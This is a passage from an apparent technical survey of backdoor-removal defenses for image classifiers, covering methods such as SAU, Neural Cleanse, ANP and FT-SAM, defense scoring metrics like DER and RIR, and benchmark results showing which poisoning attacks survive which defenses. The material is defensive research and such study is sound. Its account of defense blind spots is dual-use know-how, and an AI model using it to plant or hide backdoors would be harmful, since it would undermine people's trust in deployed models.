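and leaves out the second term where ỹᵢ is correct. This term penalizes the new network for agreeing with the victim's error. If the new network gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99, the penalty is about 4.6, and at a probability of 0.10 it is about 0.1. In the experiments λ₁, λ₂ and λ₄ were all 1, and λ₃ was 0.01.

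SAU's penalty disappears once the new network stops giving the victim's wrong label, even if it gives a different wrong label. SAU can therefore lower the ASR without fully restoring the correct labels. In Wei and colleagues' test against Blended on CIFAR-10, the defended network had an ASR of 6.14% and an R-Acc of 64.89%, so about 29% of the triggered images received some other wrong label.

SAU perturbs each image separately, so unlike I-BAU, it does not need the trigger to be the same in every image. It does assume that the trigger is within the perturbation size limit. Wei and colleagues report a failure that fits this weakness. With a limit of 0.2, SAU removed WaNet backdoors on CIFAR-10, where the warping changed pixel values by at most 0.172 on average, but not on Tiny ImageNet, where the figure was 0.348.

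Size cannot be the whole explanation, though. SAU reduced the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 to 1.53%, even though the attack's white square changes any pixel darker than 0.8 (on a scale from 0 to 1) by more than the limit. A smaller perturbation may activate the same internal response as the full square. Exceeding the limit therefore removes the theoretical guarantee, but SAU can still work.

### Neural Cleanse, CLP, RNP and ABL

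**Neural Cleanse** searches, for each class, for the smallest change that makes the network assign all images to that class. If one class needs a far smaller change than the others, with an anomaly index above 2, the defender treats that change as the trigger, adds it to clean images, and fine-tunes the network on them with their true labels. If the attacker targets many classes, none may stand out. Some attacks with several triggers also escape detection. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports maximum anomaly indices of 1.65 and 0.81 for two such attacks on CIFAR-10.

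**CLP**, or channel Lipschitzness-based pruning, assumes that a channel used by the backdoor reacts strongly to small changes in the input. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) estimates from the weights alone how strongly each channel can react, and prunes those whose value exceeds the layer's mean by more than u standard deviations. This rule would not remove a backdoor spread over many channels of ordinary sensitivity, because none of them would be outliers.

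**RNP** (reconstructive neuron pruning), by Li and colleagues, first raises the loss L on clean images until the network's accuracy is close to chance. This mainly damages the neurons that clean images use. RNP then holds the damaged weights fixed and learns a mask value for each filter that lowers L again. Filters whose masks fall toward 0 probably belong to the backdoor, and the defender prunes them from the original backdoored network. These filters are harder to separate from the rest when the same neurons serve both clean images and the backdoor.

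**ABL** (anti-backdoor learning) trains a new network on the poisoned training set instead of editing a finished one, the stated aim of *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021). It relies on networks learning triggered images faster than clean ones. The defender sets aside some of the images learned fastest, then trains the network to forget them. A trigger learned no faster than ordinary features would be hard to detect this way.

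### What each method needs

In their comparison, Zhu and colleagues gave every method that uses clean images 5% of the training set. ANP and RNP are meant to work with only 1%, or 500 images on CIFAR-10, and Zeng and colleagues also tested I-BAU with 100 images. The last column of the table below shows the setting most likely to change the result.

| Method | Clean images | Poisoned training set | Training from scratch | Main hyperparameter |
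|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | Yes | No | No | Learning rate |
| FP | Yes | No | No | Permitted loss of clean accuracy during pruning |
| ANP | Yes | No | No | Pruning threshold |
| NAD | Yes | No | No | β, the weight of the attention loss |
| I-BAU | Yes | No | No | C, the size limit on the image change |
| FT-SAM | Yes | No | No | ρ, the size limit on the weight change |
| SAU | Yes | No | No | Size limit on the image change |
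| Neural Cleanse | Yes | No | No | Anomaly-index threshold |
| CLP | No | No | No | u, the number of standard deviations |
| RNP | Yes | No | No | Pruning threshold |
| ABL | No | Yes | Yes | Share of images set aside as suspect |

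## How is a defense scored, and what can one number hide?

Removing a backdoor usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, and some defenses lower it more than others. One defense may leave the attacker in control of a fifth of the triggered images but classify clean images as well as before, while another may remove the backdoor completely but make many more mistakes on clean images. To rank defenses, benchmarks often combine the fall in ASR and the fall in C-Acc into a single score.

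### Two composite scores and two ratios

Zhu and colleagues introduced the defense effectiveness rating (DER) in the 2023 paper that proposed FT-SAM:

DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in C-Acc) + 1] / 2

Each fall is the value before the defense minus the value after it, written as a fraction. The term max(0, ·) replaces a negative number with zero, so a rise in clean accuracy counts as no change. Adding 1 and halving puts the result between 0 and 1. A defense scores 1 if it cuts ASR from 100% to 0% without losing accuracy, and 0 if it leaves ASR unchanged while accuracy drops from 100% to 0%.

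Wu and colleagues adopted DER in the extended edition of BackdoorBench, where they call it the defense effectiveness rate. They also added the robust improvement rate (RIR), which replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in R-Acc:

RIR = [max(0, rise in R-Acc) − max(0, fall in C-Acc) + 1] / 2

DER therefore measures whether triggered images stop going to the target class, and RIR measures whether they go back to their correct classes.

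Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, ran 16 removal defenses in 122,236 experiments and did not use a composite. They reported ASR as it stands, along with an accuracy reduction ratio (ARR) and a recovery difference ratio (RDR):

ARR = (C-Acc before − C-Acc after) / C-Acc before

RDR = (C-Acc before − R-Acc after) / C-Acc before

The ideal value of both ratios is 0. Dividing by the starting accuracy matters when datasets differ in difficulty. For example, in Zhu and colleagues' experiments on Tiny ImageNet, ANP lowered average clean accuracy from 56.35% to 42.27%. This is a loss of a quarter of the starting accuracy, so ARR is 0.25, but the 14-point drop lowers DER by only 0.07.

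Subtracting one ratio from the other gives

RDR − ARR = (C-Acc after − R-Acc after) / C-Acc before

This difference measures how much worse the defended model does on triggered images than on clean ones. It is slightly inexact because R-Acc leaves out images of the target class.

In the ANP run described earlier, against BadNets at a 10% poisoning ratio, ASR fell by 86.94 points, R-Acc rose by 78.60 and C-Acc fell by 4.39. These changes give a DER of 0.913 and an RIR of 0.871. The ARR is 0.048 and the RDR is 0.088, so about half of the shortfall on triggered images comes from the general loss of accuracy, and the rest is specific to those images.

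### Six worked cases

The cases below are invented. Each starts with a victim model at 93% C-Acc. ASR before the defense is 100%, except in the weak-attack row, where ASR starts at 60% and R-Acc at 37%.

| What the defense does | C-Acc after | ASR after | R-Acc after | DER | RIR | ARR | RDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 100% | 0% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Removes the backdoor and ruins the classifier | 10% | 0% | 11.1% | 0.585 | 0.141 | 0.892 | 0.881 |
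| Leaves some of the backdoor, at no cost | 93% | 20% | 75% | 0.900 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.194 |
| Removes the backdoor at a cost of 20 points | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.900 | 0.765 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| Fully removes a weak attack, at no cost | 93% | 0% | 93% | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0 | 0 |
| Sends triggered images to wrong, non-target classes | 92% | 0% | 10% | 0.995 | 0.545 | 0.011 | 0.892 |

A defense that does nothing scores 0.5, so most of the useful range of DER lies between 0.5 and 1. A defense that lowers ASR only from 100% to 80% can still score 0.6, which may look like a moderate success.

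The ruined classifier has a DER of 0.585, higher than the untouched victim's, because DER exceeds 0.5 whenever ASR falls by more points than clean accuracy does. The row has the same final figures as the collapsed vision transformer described earlier. RIR is much better for this case, with a score of 0.141, because almost no triggered image regains its correct label.

Real results can come close to this. In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, ABL reduced the ASR of the SIG attack from 97.87% to 0.00% but also lowered clean accuracy from 84.49% to 48.06%. The model misclassified more than half of ordinary images and still had a DER of 0.807. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) found that on ImageNet-1K, a dataset of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, all but one of the defenses it compared either left a high ASR or reduced clean accuracy to near zero. The second kind of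 failure would tend to get a higher DER. For example, lowering ASR from 100% to 95% without reducing accuracy scores 0.525, while removing the backdoor but reducing accuracy from 70% to 0% scores 0.65.

### One point of ASR for one point of accuracy

The two rows that score 0.900 differ in who is harmed. Losing 20 points of clean accuracy affects everyone who uses the classifier. An ASR of 20% matters only when someone applies the trigger, but that person may be able to try again. If each attempt on a new image succeeded independently with a probability of 20%, five attempts would give a 67% chance of at least one success. Which defense is better depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm each kind of error does, but DER always gives clean accuracy and ASR equal weight.

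Two defenses in Zhu and colleagues' experiments have almost the same score for this reason. Against the LF attack, fine-pruning left an ASR of 21.32% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, for a DER of 0.8839. ABL left an ASR of 0.86% but lowered clean accuracy by more than 21 points, for a DER of 0.8844. Doubling the weight on accuracy would put fine-pruning well ahead, and doubling the weight on ASR would put ABL ahead.

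### A weak attack limits the score

DER depends on how far ASR falls, so it can never exceed (1 + ASR before) / 2. For an attack that starts at 60% ASR, the limit is 0.8, even if the defense removes the backdoor completely without reducing clean accuracy. BackdoorBench includes much weaker attacks. At a poisoning ratio of 0.1%, the BadNets victim described earlier has an ASR of 1.23%, so no defense can score above 0.506 on it. At a ratio of 10%, the limit for the same attack is 0.975.

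DER can be misleading when an attack is weak, as one variant of BadNets shows. In the all-to-all version, the trigger shifts every image to the class after its own, so the network must still recognize an image to mislabel it as the attacker intends. On Tiny ImageNet, where the victim's clean accuracy was only 55.99%, the attack reached an ASR of 27.81%. The highest possible DER was therefore 0.639. FT-SAM reduced the ASR to 2.09% and scored 0.610, which would be a poor result against a strong attack but is close to the maximum here.

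A low DER can also mean that the defense failed. In Wu and colleagues' heat map of scores, most defenses do badly against Blended on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, at least, a weak attack cannot be the reason, because Blended reaches an ASR above 99% at the higher poisoning ratios. The ASR before the defense is enough to distinguish a failed defense from a weak attack.

### Removing the target label without restoring the right one

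The last row of the table shows a model that no longer assigns triggered images to the attacker's target class but still misclassifies 90% of them. Its DER is nearly perfect at 0.995, while its RIR is 0.545 and its RDR is 0.892. If the trigger were a sticker on a stop sign and the target class were "speed limit", the car's classifier might now label the sign "yield", which would still be enough for an attacker who only wanted it misclassified.

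Despite this, Dunnett and colleagues found that of the papers on the removal methods they surveyed, only the SAU paper had measured recovery. In their own experiments, RDR was often worse than one would expect from ASR and lost accuracy alone.

RIR can also understate how well a defense works on a difficult dataset, where R-Acc cannot rise very far because a defended model rarely classifies triggered images better than clean ones. If clean accuracy is 56%, a defense that raises R-Acc from 0 to 56% without lowering clean accuracy has recovered everything it reasonably could, but its RIR is only 0.78. Its RDR is 0, because that ratio compares recovery with the victim's original accuracy.

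The same problem affects a simpler measure of recovery, the gap between ASR + R-Acc and 100%. Wu and colleagues found that this gap grows with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 to GTSRB to CIFAR-100 to Tiny ImageNet, and concluded that recovery is harder when there are more classes to choose from. Part of the growth must come from ordinary errors, since a normally trained PreAct-ResNet18 is only 57.81% accurate on Tiny ImageNet. But ordinary errors cannot explain why the gap is larger on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, because clean accuracy is higher on GTSRB (98.11% against 93.65%), so the number of classes may also matter.

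### What the two clips discard

The two max(0, ·) terms are called clips. Zhu and colleagues wrote that they added them because ASR and clean accuracy rarely rise after a defense. The clips also keep DER between 0 and 1.

DER clips the drop in ASR at zero, so it hides cases where a defense strengthens the backdoor. If ASR rises from 50% to 70% and accuracy stays the same, DER is 0.5, the same as if the defense had done nothing. In the published results, Neural Cleanse has a DER of 0.500 against Input-Aware, although ASR rose from 98.35% to 98.98%.

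The clip on accuracy matters more often, because fine-tuning can improve a victim that was poorly trained or that the attack itself damaged. Clean accuracy rises in 24 of the 90 attack-defense pairs in Zhu and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 comparison (counted from their results). Discarding these gains can change which defense comes first. Consider their clean-label attack, which, like SIG, keeps the original labels. It leaves the victim with a clean accuracy of 84.55%:

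| Defense | C-Acc after | ASR after | DER | DER without clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 82.55% | 0.18% | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| FT-SAM | 90.72% | 3.52% | 0.982 | 1.013 |

ANP ranks first with clipping, although its model ends up eight points less accurate. Without clipping, FT-SAM ranks first, with a score above 1.

Because DER's clip hides accuracy gains, a reader who sees only DER cannot tell that the victim was weak to begin with. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) calculate in *TARE* that the clip hides gains in 13 of 15 public BackdoorBench results for attacks with undertrained victims. There is still a reasonable argument for ignoring such gains, since extra training may have caused them and higher accuracy is weak evidence of how well a defense removes backdoors.

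### Averages and worst cases

Suppose a defense scores 0.99 against two attacks and 0.5 against a third, which it does not weaken at all. Its average is 0.83. A defense that left an ASR of about 35% against all three, without reducing accuracy, would have the same average. Adding easy attacks to the benchmark makes the first defense's failure harder to see. With eight attacks at 0.99 and one at 0.5, its average rises to 0.94.

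An average over attacks is the expected result if the attack is drawn at random from the benchmark's list. But real attackers choose their attack, and one who knows which defense is in use would choose an attack that it cannot stop.

Medians can hide failures in the same way, since a defense that fails in 40% of its runs can still have a low median ASR. Dunnett and colleagues report that fine-pruning, BNP and CLP all have low median ASRs but a heavy tail of high ones, which is visible in the study's box plots.

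Clean accuracy is also an average. Song, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* that when C classes have equal numbers of test images, an accuracy loss of δ in one class lowers overall accuracy by only δ/C, and gains in other classes can cancel that drop.

The average DERs that Zhu and colleagues report match the DER formula applied to average C-Acc and average ASR, rather than the mean of the individual scores. The difference is small. For Neural Cleanse, the reported average is 0.645, while the mean of its ten scores is 0.642. Averaging first lets an accuracy gain on one attack offset a loss on another before the clip can discard the gain.

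### One ranking, or several columns?

The main argument for a composite score is that it condenses a large number of results. BackdoorBench reports 11,492 attack-defense pairs, so C-Acc, ASR and R-Acc alone come to more than 34,000 numbers. With DER, Wu and colleagues could fit a grid of attacks and defenses into a heat map, where it is easy to see that most defenses handle BadNets well and that scores drop on Tiny ImageNet. A composite also keeps a defense from scoring well by destroying the model, which gives the best ASR, or by doing nothing, which preserves clean accuracy perfectly.

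The alternatives rank the same defenses differently. The table below applies several rules to Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, which cover ten attacks at a 10% poisoning ratio. The last two columns count the attacks on which a defense meets a threshold. The thresholds of 5% for ASR and 3 points for lost accuracy are illustrative.

| Defense | Average DER | Lowest DER | Highest ASR left | Attacks with ASR ≤ 5% | Same, and C-Acc falls by ≤ 3 points |
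|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-SAM | 0.966 | 0.867 | 4.91% | 10 | 10 |
| I-BAU | 0.935 | 0.853 | 18.99% | 6 | 3 |
| FP | 0.870 | 0.606 | 78.72% | 3 | 3 |
| NAD | 0.860 | 0.612 | 75.47% | 3 | 3 |
| ANP | 0.826 | 0.500 | 97.24% | 4 | 4 |
| FT | 0.785 | 0.523 | 93.89% | 3 | 3 |
| ABL | 0.733 | 0.283 | 98.82% | 7 | 0 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.645 | 0.500 | 99.06% | 3 | 2 |

FT-SAM ranks first under every scoring rule in the FT-SAM paper's own comparison, but the order of the other defenses depends on the rule. ANP has a higher average DER than plain fine-tuning, but its worst-case DER is lower because it barely weakened the SIG attack.

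Judging a defense by its lowest DER again penalizes it for weak attacks. FT-SAM and I-BAU both score lowest against all-to-all BadNets, which started with an ASR of 74.42%, so no defense could score above 0.872. Neither defense failed there, as they reduced the ASR to 1.03% and 1.29%, respectively. The highest remaining ASR is a better measure of a defense's worst failure, provided that clean accuracy is reported with it.

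A worst-case score depends on which attacks are tested, and one unlucky run can determine it. The tests should include simple attacks, because a defense that copes with hard attacks does not always stop easy ones. Abad and colleagues therefore recommend testing at several levels of difficulty. In their experiments, BadNets, a simple attack, still had an attack success rate of 93.8% after one method filtered the training data.

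A pass threshold is easier to interpret than an average because it gives the number of attacks a defense stopped by a fixed standard. Xu and colleagues count a backdoor as removed if the residual ASR is at most 5%, and they note that the test also needs a minimum clean accuracy, because a destroyed model would otherwise pass. ABL, for example, meets the ASR limit on seven attacks, the second-highest count in the table, but loses more than 3 points of accuracy on all seven. The accuracy limit also puts ANP ahead of I-BAU, which loses more than 4 points on three of the six attacks it otherwise passes.

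However, thresholds treat near misses and large failures alike. Fine-tuning left SIG with an ASR of 5.74%, which counts as a failure just as 93.89% does. The thresholds also need justification. On the 9,000 triggered CIFAR-10 test images, an ASR of 5% means that the model still assigns 450 to the attacker's class, which may be acceptable in software that sorts photos but not in a car.

Reporting each measure in its own column avoids these choices. If a table gives C-Acc, ASR and R-Acc both before and after the defense, a reader can work out every score in this section and apply whatever limits suit the application. A reader can't recover those measures from DER alone, because a DER of 0.9 could come from either of two very different rows in the table of worked cases. Xu and colleagues report that BackdoorBench's public leaderboard gives the accuracies without DER. Dunnett and colleagues plot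 ARR and RDR against ASR, which keeps the measures separate and still fits sixteen defenses in one figure.

Someone deploying a defense can fill in only part of such a table. They can estimate ARR from clean images, but measuring ASR and RDR requires experiments where the researchers know the trigger. Even in those experiments, researchers often don't report every metric. Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 defense papers, covering detection as well as removal. They found that about 65% of those at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported ASR, but only about 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy.

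## Does any defense stop every attack?

No removal defense in BackdoorBench's published results stops every attack in every setting. ANP comes closest in the 2022 edition. It has no failures on PreAct-ResNet18 at a 10% poisoning ratio, but it fails on some attacks when the network or the ratio changes. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD each fail on more than half of the attacks even on PreAct-ResNet18 at 10%.

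A defense fails here if the ASR is above 5% after it is applied, the same limit Xu and colleagues use. The rule doesn't include clean accuracy or R-Acc, so a defense can pass and still be a poor choice.

### The 2022 results

The table below gives single-seed results that Wu and colleagues published in 2022 for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning ratio. Each cell shows C-Acc / ASR in percent, with failures in bold.

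| Attack | No defense | FT | FP | NAD | Neural Cleanse | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.32 / 95.03 | 89.96 / 1.48 | 91.31 / **57.13** | 89.87 / 2.14 | 89.05 / 1.27 | 84.17 / 0.73 |
| Blended | 93.47 / 99.92 | 92.78 / **96.11** | 93.17 / **99.26** | 92.17 / **97.69** | 93.47 / **99.92** | 86.58 / 2.19 |
| LC | 84.59 / 99.92 | 90.83 / **11.34** | 89.53 / 0.44 | 90.54 / **11.28** | 90.43 / **6.99** | 82.16 / 4.81 |
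| SIG | 84.48 / 98.27 | 90.80 / 2.37 | 89.10 / **26.20** | 90.02 / **10.66** | 84.48 / **98.27** | 77.97 / 0.01 |
| LF | 93.19 / 99.28 | 92.37 / **78.44** | 92.90 / **98.97** | 92.37 / **47.83** | 91.62 / 1.41 | 85.15 / 0.60 |
| SSBA | 92.88 / 97.86 | 92.14 / **74.79** | 92.54 / **83.50** | 91.91 / **77.40** | 90.99 / 0.58 | 86.54 / 0.39 |
| Input-Aware | 90.67 / 98.26 | 93.12 / 1.72 | 91.74 / 0.04 | 93.18 / 1.68 | 92.61 / 0.76 | 90.36 / 1.64 |
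| WaNet | 91.25 / 89.73 | 93.48 / **17.10** | 91.46 / 1.09 | 93.17 / **22.98** | 91.80 / **7.53** | 85.73 / 0.43 |

All eight attacks planted a strong backdoor, so a low ASR after a defense reflects a real drop. The next table lists the attacks that each defense missed, with results at a 5% ratio as a check.

| Defense | Missed at 10% | Missed at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| FT | Blended, LC, LF, SSBA, WaNet | All except BadNets |
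| FP | BadNets, Blended, SIG, LF, SSBA | All eight |
| NAD | Blended, LC, SIG, LF, SSBA, WaNet | All except BadNets |
| Neural Cleanse | Blended, LC, SIG, WaNet | Blended, SIG, LF, Input-Aware, WaNet |
| ANP | None | Blended, LC |

The overall result would be the same with a limit of 20% instead of 10%. FT would still fail to stop three attacks, FP five, NAD four and Neural Cleanse two.

Blended was the hardest attack to remove at this ratio, and only ANP stopped it. All five defenses stopped Input-Aware, even though its trigger differs from image to image and the attacker controls the training, so a more elaborate attack is not always harder to remove.

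In two of fine-pruning's three successes, ASR was low but the model still misclassified most triggered images. Against LC, ASR was 0.44% and R-Acc was only 13.32%, so the model gave about 86% of triggered images a wrong label other than the attacker's target. Against Input-Aware, it did so for about 55%. Fine-tuning had a similarly low ASR against Input-Aware, with an R-Acc of 90.53%.

The 2022 edition did not test I-BAU. By the same limit, I-BAU failed to stop four of ten attacks in Zhu and colleagues' 2023 comparison, and FT-SAM stopped all ten. However, Zhu and colleagues developed FT-SAM themselves.

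ABL, a method outside the removal group that trains a new network from the poisoned data, also came close to stopping every attack in 2022. It missed only Input-Aware at 10%. However, its clean accuracy was at least 8 points below the victim model's on every attack, and more than 26 points below on SIG and Input-Aware.

### How far ANP's success extends

ANP reduced clean accuracy by 5.4 points on average across the eight attacks, and by 8.0 points on LF. FT, FP and NAD never reduced it by more than 1.5 points. ANP's R-Acc was above 79% on five attacks but only about 49% on SIG. On SIG, the defended model classified almost no triggered images as the target class, but it gave about half of them another wrong label.

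The accuracy loss is partly due to the benchmark's rule for when to stop pruning. In the main results, Wu and colleagues allowed ANP the same 10% loss of clean accuracy as fine-pruning. The figures given earlier for ANP on BadNets, including an ASR of 8.09%, come from a separate test with a fixed pruning threshold of 0.2. In the main results, which did not use that threshold, ANP left an ASR of 0.73%.

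At a 5% ratio, ANP left an ASR of 11.98% on Blended and 5.06% on LC. The LC failure is marginal, because the change from 4.81% to 5.06% is about 22 images. The Blended failure is larger, but the other four removal defenses all left an ASR above 98% on that attack.

ANP does worse on other networks. On DenseNet-161 at 10%, it left an ASR of 20.44% on LC and 6.73% on LF. On MobileNetV3-Large, it failed to stop five attacks, including Blended (95.02% ASR) and Input-Aware (89.17%). On EfficientNet-B3, it barely changed the C-Acc or ASR of the models attacked with Blended and SIG.

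Later work does not confirm that any defense stops every attack, even on PreAct-ResNet18. Zhu and colleagues found in 2023 that ANP barely weakened SIG at a 10% poisoning ratio, whereas in the 2022 results SIG's attack success rate (ASR) after ANP was 0.01%. Different pruning settings could explain the gap, since ANP's result depends heavily on how many neurons it removes. In the 2024 extended edition, Wu and colleagues reported that ANP and I-BAU do relatively well at all five poisoning ratios, "except on a few attacks".

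### Repeated runs in 2026

Each cell in the 2022 table comes from one victim and one seed. *TARE*, an October 2026 preprint by Xu and colleagues, tests whether such results repeat. It trains several victims per attack with BackdoorBench's pipeline, again using PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 and a 10% ratio, and counts how often each defense reaches an ASR of 5% or less.

FT, FP and NAD removed BadNets in 33 of 33 runs, but succeeded in only 1 of 69 runs against four other attacks. These were Blended and LF, both in the table above, FTrojanNN, which hides its trigger in an image's frequency components, and Refool, whose trigger imitates a reflection. All three defenses were tested on each victim model, so the 33 runs come from 11 models and the 69 from 23. Even so, a difference this large cannot plausibly be due to an unlucky seed.

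These counts confirm the 2022 failures on Blended and LF, and the successes of FT and NAD on BadNets. They contradict one result for fine-pruning, which left an ASR of 57.13% on BadNets in 2022 but removed the backdoor from all 11 victims in 2026. Because it succeeded every time in 2026, a change in the code or settings seems a more likely explanation than chance. The 2022 figure is therefore not a reliable guide to fine-pruning's typical result on BadNets.

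The defenses also did better against WaNet in the newer runs. In 2022, FT and NAD left ASRs of 17.10% and 22.98%. In the newer runs, FT, FP and NAD succeeded in 21 of 24 attempts between them, counting only the eight of 11 victims in which WaNet had planted a strong backdoor.

The other defenses did better than the fine-tuning family on the harder attacks. ANP, I-BAU and SAU each removed BadNets from all 11 victims and Blended from at least half of its victims. ANP also succeeded at least half the time on LF, FTrojanNN, Refool, WaNet and BPP. A success rate of at least half still allows many failures, and ANP's threshold in these runs was chosen using ASR on the test set, which a real defender cannot measure.

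The success on BadNets does not carry over to every setup. Xu and colleagues also trained a plain ResNet-18 on BadNets at a 5% poisoning ratio, outside BackdoorBench's pipeline, and fine-tuning removed the backdoor from only one of eight victim models. The average ASR afterward was 37%. Even the easiest attack in the benchmark can survive fine-tuning with a different model, poisoning ratio and training code.

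### Why fine-tuning misses attacks

As described earlier, fine-tuning hardly changes the weights of a victim that already classifies the clean images well. Wu and colleagues tested a related explanation on the LC attack. In the 2022 results, fine-tuning left an ASR of 96.34% at a 5% poisoning ratio but only 11.34% at 10%. Fine-tuning also changed the neurons' responses to triggered images much less at 5%. The victims' accuracy on the clean images used for fine-tuning was 99% at 5% and 92% at 10%, so the victim at 10% had more errors to correct and its weights could change more.

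The size of the target class probably explains much of that difference. LC alters only airplane images, and CIFAR-10 has 5,000 of them. At a 10% ratio the attack alters them all, so every airplane in the victim's training data has the trigger. Airplanes should make up about a tenth of the fine-tuning images, and a victim that misclassified most airplanes would have an accuracy close to 92%. Fine-tuning then trains the network to recognize ordinary airplanes.

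SIG has the same constraint and follows the same pattern. Fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 96.42% at 5% poisoning but 2.37% at 10%, while clean accuracy rose from 84.48% to 90.80%. Fine-tuning's success on SIG in the main table may therefore depend on the extreme case where the attacker has altered every image of the target class.

A poor fit to clean images does not always make a backdoor easier to remove, though. Xu and colleagues trained some BadNets victims with a learning rate that never decreased. These victims probably fitted clean images less well, since never-poisoned models trained the same way reached 91.09% clean accuracy, compared with 93.71% under the normal schedule. Yet the fine-tuning defenses FT, FP and NAD succeeded in only 15 of 33 runs on them, down from 33 of 33.

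The shape of the loss around the victim's weights may also matter. A backdoor is in a "sharp" region if small changes to the weights quickly raise the loss on triggered images, and in a "flat" region if they do not. On PreAct-ResNet18 at a 10% ratio, Wu and colleagues found sharp regions for BadNets, Input-Aware, WaNet and SSBA, and flat ones for LF and SIG.

Fine-tuning should remove a sharp backdoor more easily. This expectation fits fine-tuning's low ASRs on BadNets and Input-Aware and its high ASR on LF, but not its failure on SSBA. The measurement was not designed to test removal, so the link between sharpness and removal remains a hypothesis.

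NAD has a different problem with Blended. Wu and colleagues varied the strength of its distillation term at a 5% ratio and found that weak distillation did not lower the ASR, while strong distillation severely reduced clean accuracy. NAD's failure on Blended in the benchmark therefore does not come from a badly chosen distillation strength.

### Why Neural Cleanse and ABL miss attacks

In the 2022 figures for Blended, Neural Cleanse left C-Acc and ASR unchanged at 93.47% and 99.92%. The SIG figures did not change either. Neural Cleanse evidently did not repair these two models, so it failed at detection rather than at repair.

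Neural Cleanse's repair can work on Blended. Wu and colleagues report that, at the same 10% ratio, it changed the VGG-19 and DenseNet-161 models and reduced Blended's ASR to 1.79% and 1.01%, respectively. Blended may escape detection partly because it alters the whole image, while the detector looks for unusually small changes. That cannot be the whole explanation, because LF and SSBA also alter the whole image and Neural Cleanse removed both from PreAct-ResNet18.

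The newer runs confirm that the detector is unreliable. Neural Cleanse removed BadNets from eight of 11 victims but succeeded on fewer than half of the Blended and Refool victims. Xu and colleagues also ran it on never-poisoned twins, models trained with the victim's recipe, schedule and seed but without effective poison. Across seven attacks, the detector raised a false alarm on 16 of 50 twins (added up from their results). It therefore misses real backdoors and leads the defender to alter models that have none.

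ABL failed on LC at a 5% ratio because it was forgetting ordinary images. Wu and colleagues checked the 500 training images that the method set aside as suspect and found that none carried the trigger at 5%, while all 500 did at 10%. The 2022 results match this, with an ASR of 99.37% at 5% and 0.00% at 10%.

### The extended edition's two readings

The extended edition's main overview uses PreAct-ResNet18 at a 5% poisoning ratio. In its DER heat map, scores are high against BadNets but low against Blended on all four datasets, and most defenses score lower on Tiny ImageNet. Wu and colleagues conclude that Blended, despite its age, is still a strong test.

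The same overview plots C-Acc against ASR. Wu and colleagues conclude from this plot that most defenses effectively weaken backdoors without a large loss of clean accuracy, because most points lie at about the same C-Acc as the undefended models. This sounds more favorable than the heat map, but the height of the points measures something different. It shows only how much clean accuracy a model kept, so a defense that did nothing would also leave it unchanged.

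Fine-pruning in the 2022 edition is a clear example. At a 5% ratio, it changed clean accuracy by less than 0.4 points on every attack, but it missed all eight:

| Attack | C-Acc before | C-Acc after FP | ASR before | ASR after FP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.64% | 92.47% | 88.74% | 17.47% |
| Blended | 93.67% | 93.46% | 99.61% | 98.87% |
| LC | 93.29% | 93.38% | 99.50% | 96.71% |
| SIG | 93.64% | 93.27% | 97.09% | 99.79% |
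| LF | 93.35% | 93.14% | 98.03% | 98.37% |
| SSBA | 93.27% | 93.05% | 94.91% | 87.14% |
| Input-Aware | 91.52% | 91.89% | 90.20% | 52.74% |
| WaNet | 91.76% | 92.14% | 85.50% | 26.10% |

Weakening an attack is also a lower standard than removing it. Fine-pruning lowered the ASR on six of the eight attacks. On BadNets the ASR fell by 71 points, but about one in six triggered images would still succeed. On Blended it fell by less than one point, so the DER is about 0.503, barely above the score for doing nothing.

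Both readings can be true. The first describes most points in the plot, and Blended is only one of the twelve attacks, so a defense may weaken the other eleven and still fail on Blended.

Xu and colleagues' results support the finding on Blended for FT, FP and NAD, but their results for ANP, I-BAU and SAU show that Blended can be removed. They used only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so their experiments do not test the drop on Tiny ImageNet. That drop varies by defense. In the 2022 edition, at a 5% ratio, ABL missed four attacks on CIFAR-10, yet Wu and colleagues describe it as very effective against all the attacks on Tiny ImageNet.

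### TrojanZoo

*TrojanZoo*, an earlier unified benchmark that Pang, Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, includes eight attacks and 14 defenses. Wu and colleagues call it the benchmark most similar to their own. It analyzes how defenses trade robustness against utility, and accurate detection of a backdoor against recovery from it. It also examines how the definition of a trigger affects a defense.

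## Have newer defenses improved on fine-tuning and fine-pruning?

Most newer removal defenses have not clearly improved on fine-tuning (FT) and fine-pruning (FP), which date from 2018. The main exceptions, FT-SAM and SAU, lower the attack success rate (ASR) more reliably than FT, but they can greatly reduce clean accuracy when the defender has few clean images. The broadest evidence comes from Dunnett and colleagues, who compared 16 removal defenses in November 2024.

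### The 2024 comparison

Dunnett and colleagues used BackdoorBench's code and default attack settings, and added five defenses. They tested defenses against eight attacks (BadNets, Blended, SIG, LF, SSBA, Input-Aware, WaNet and BPP) on three datasets (CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet). They used four networks (PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19 with batch normalization, EfficientNet-B3 and MobileNetV3-Large) and poisoning ratios of 1%, 5% and 10%. Combining these gives 288 attack scenarios.

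In each scenario, the defenses received 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, and the researchers repeated each run with ten random draws of those images. The repeats show how much a defense's results depend on which images it receives, but not how much they vary between victim models trained with different seeds.

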